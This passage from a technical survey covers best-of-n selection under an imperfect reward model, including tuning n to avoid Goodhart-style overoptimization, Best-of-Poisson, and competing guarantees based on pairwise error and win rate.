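which is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1000. The curve turns twice, although best-of-n meets the theorem's conditions. The conclusion does hold if true reward, averaged over outputs at each score quantile, changes direction at most once as the quantile rises. That seems plausible for many scorers, but a developer who finds one peak should still check larger values of n.

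Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both scores and true rewards, converts the scores to quantiles, and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops changing. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the temperature at which score and true reward are uncorrelated among the returned outputs, so that pushing the score higher no longer raises the true reward.

They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many draws. For continuous scores, the density ratio at score quantile u is

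$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

The largest density ratio under Best-of-Poisson is μ + 1, which equals the mean number of draws, so the bound by mean draws is exact. With a mean of 100 draws, the KL divergence is 3.605 nats, slightly below that of best-of-100. Best-of-Poisson has the advantage that μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number. Khalaf and colleagues find that when scores are uniform, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

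One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt, all generated with Pythia 1.4B. The true reward was set equal to the score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. When this exception covered the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. At n = 50, ordinary best-of-n returns an answer from that top 5% 92% of the time.

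A more realistic experiment used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some runs the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or the temperature stopped selection at the peak. The best choice was not to select when the small model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's.

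That experiment had about 10 million answers with known true rewards, because another model supplied the rewards. A developer who relies on human judgments will have far fewer, and few of them will fall in the top 1% of scores, which determine where the peak is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue more generally that the breaking point can't be located in advance for general-purpose AI, and they call for a principled limit on optimization. Their argument is about training. For selection, a cap on the number of draws limits harm even if the developer doesn't know where the peak is, but it doesn't guarantee a gain.

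### Is best-of-n the right method?

Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal. They measure success by average true reward and assume that the scorer has a small mean squared error on base outputs. Best-of-n does poorly under that assumption because its chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to n, and the error it might incur grows in proportion to the square root of n (see the table of guaranteed gains above). Their alternative, which weights outputs linearly above a threshold, limits that divergence however many draws are available.

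Sriraman and Block reply that this assumption and this goal fit practice badly. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it makes the squared error much larger. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, so the numerical value of the true reward may not mean much. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the scorer by its *pairwise error*, roughly the fraction of pairs of base outputs that it ranks differently from the true reward, and measure success by win rate.

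The counting argument gives a simple guarantee in their setting. Let η be the pairwise error. For continuous scores, the best-of-n winner beats a fresh draw with probability n/(n+1) according to the scorer. The scorer misjudges a pair of base draws with probability η, and selection can make such a misjudgment at most n times as likely. The true win rate is therefore at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-n\,\eta$$

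The guaranteed win rate is largest when n + 1 = 1/√η, where η is the pairwise error, and it then equals (1 − √η)². With an error of 1%, the best choice is n = 9, which guarantees a win rate of 0.81. With an error of 0.01%, n = 99 guarantees 0.98. If the error is above about 8.6%, the guarantee falls below one half, which is the win rate without selection.

This guarantee is cruder than Sriraman and Block's own result, mentioned earlier, that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal. They also propose a variant whose guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows, and prove that Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse than this variant. The two papers' results are compatible because their assumptions and goals differ. Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly either performed better than the more complicated method or needed fewer draws.

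However, win rate does not reflect how bad a losing output is. Suppose a scorer is accurate except that it gives its top rating to an output with base probability 0.001 and true reward −1,000. Its pairwise error is at most 0.002. Best-of-10 returns this output about 1% of the time, which lowers the win rate by only about one percentage point, but the output's contribution to average true reward falls from −1 to about −10. A small pairwise error therefore does not guarantee a good average reward, as Sriraman and Block prove. Win rate may be a sensible aim for a chatbot whose worst answer is merely unhelpful, but it is a poor one where a single answer can do great harm.

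Hsu and colleagues argue that the choice between best-of-n and the linear weighting of Huang and colleagues should depend on the prompt. They consider scores with a fixed maximum. If few of the model's answers score near that maximum, best-of-n does better in their analysis, because a cautious rule seldom returns the few excellent answers. If many do, linear weighting does better. (They call this second case "heavy-tailed", in a different sense from Kwa and colleagues, since a score with a maximum can't have heavy tails in the usual sense.) Their method estimates the shape of the score distribution from each prompt's candidates and adjusts its caution to match. They report that it did better than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. It always returns one of the n candidates, so on every prompt it can still multiply the probability of a rare harm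 by at most n.
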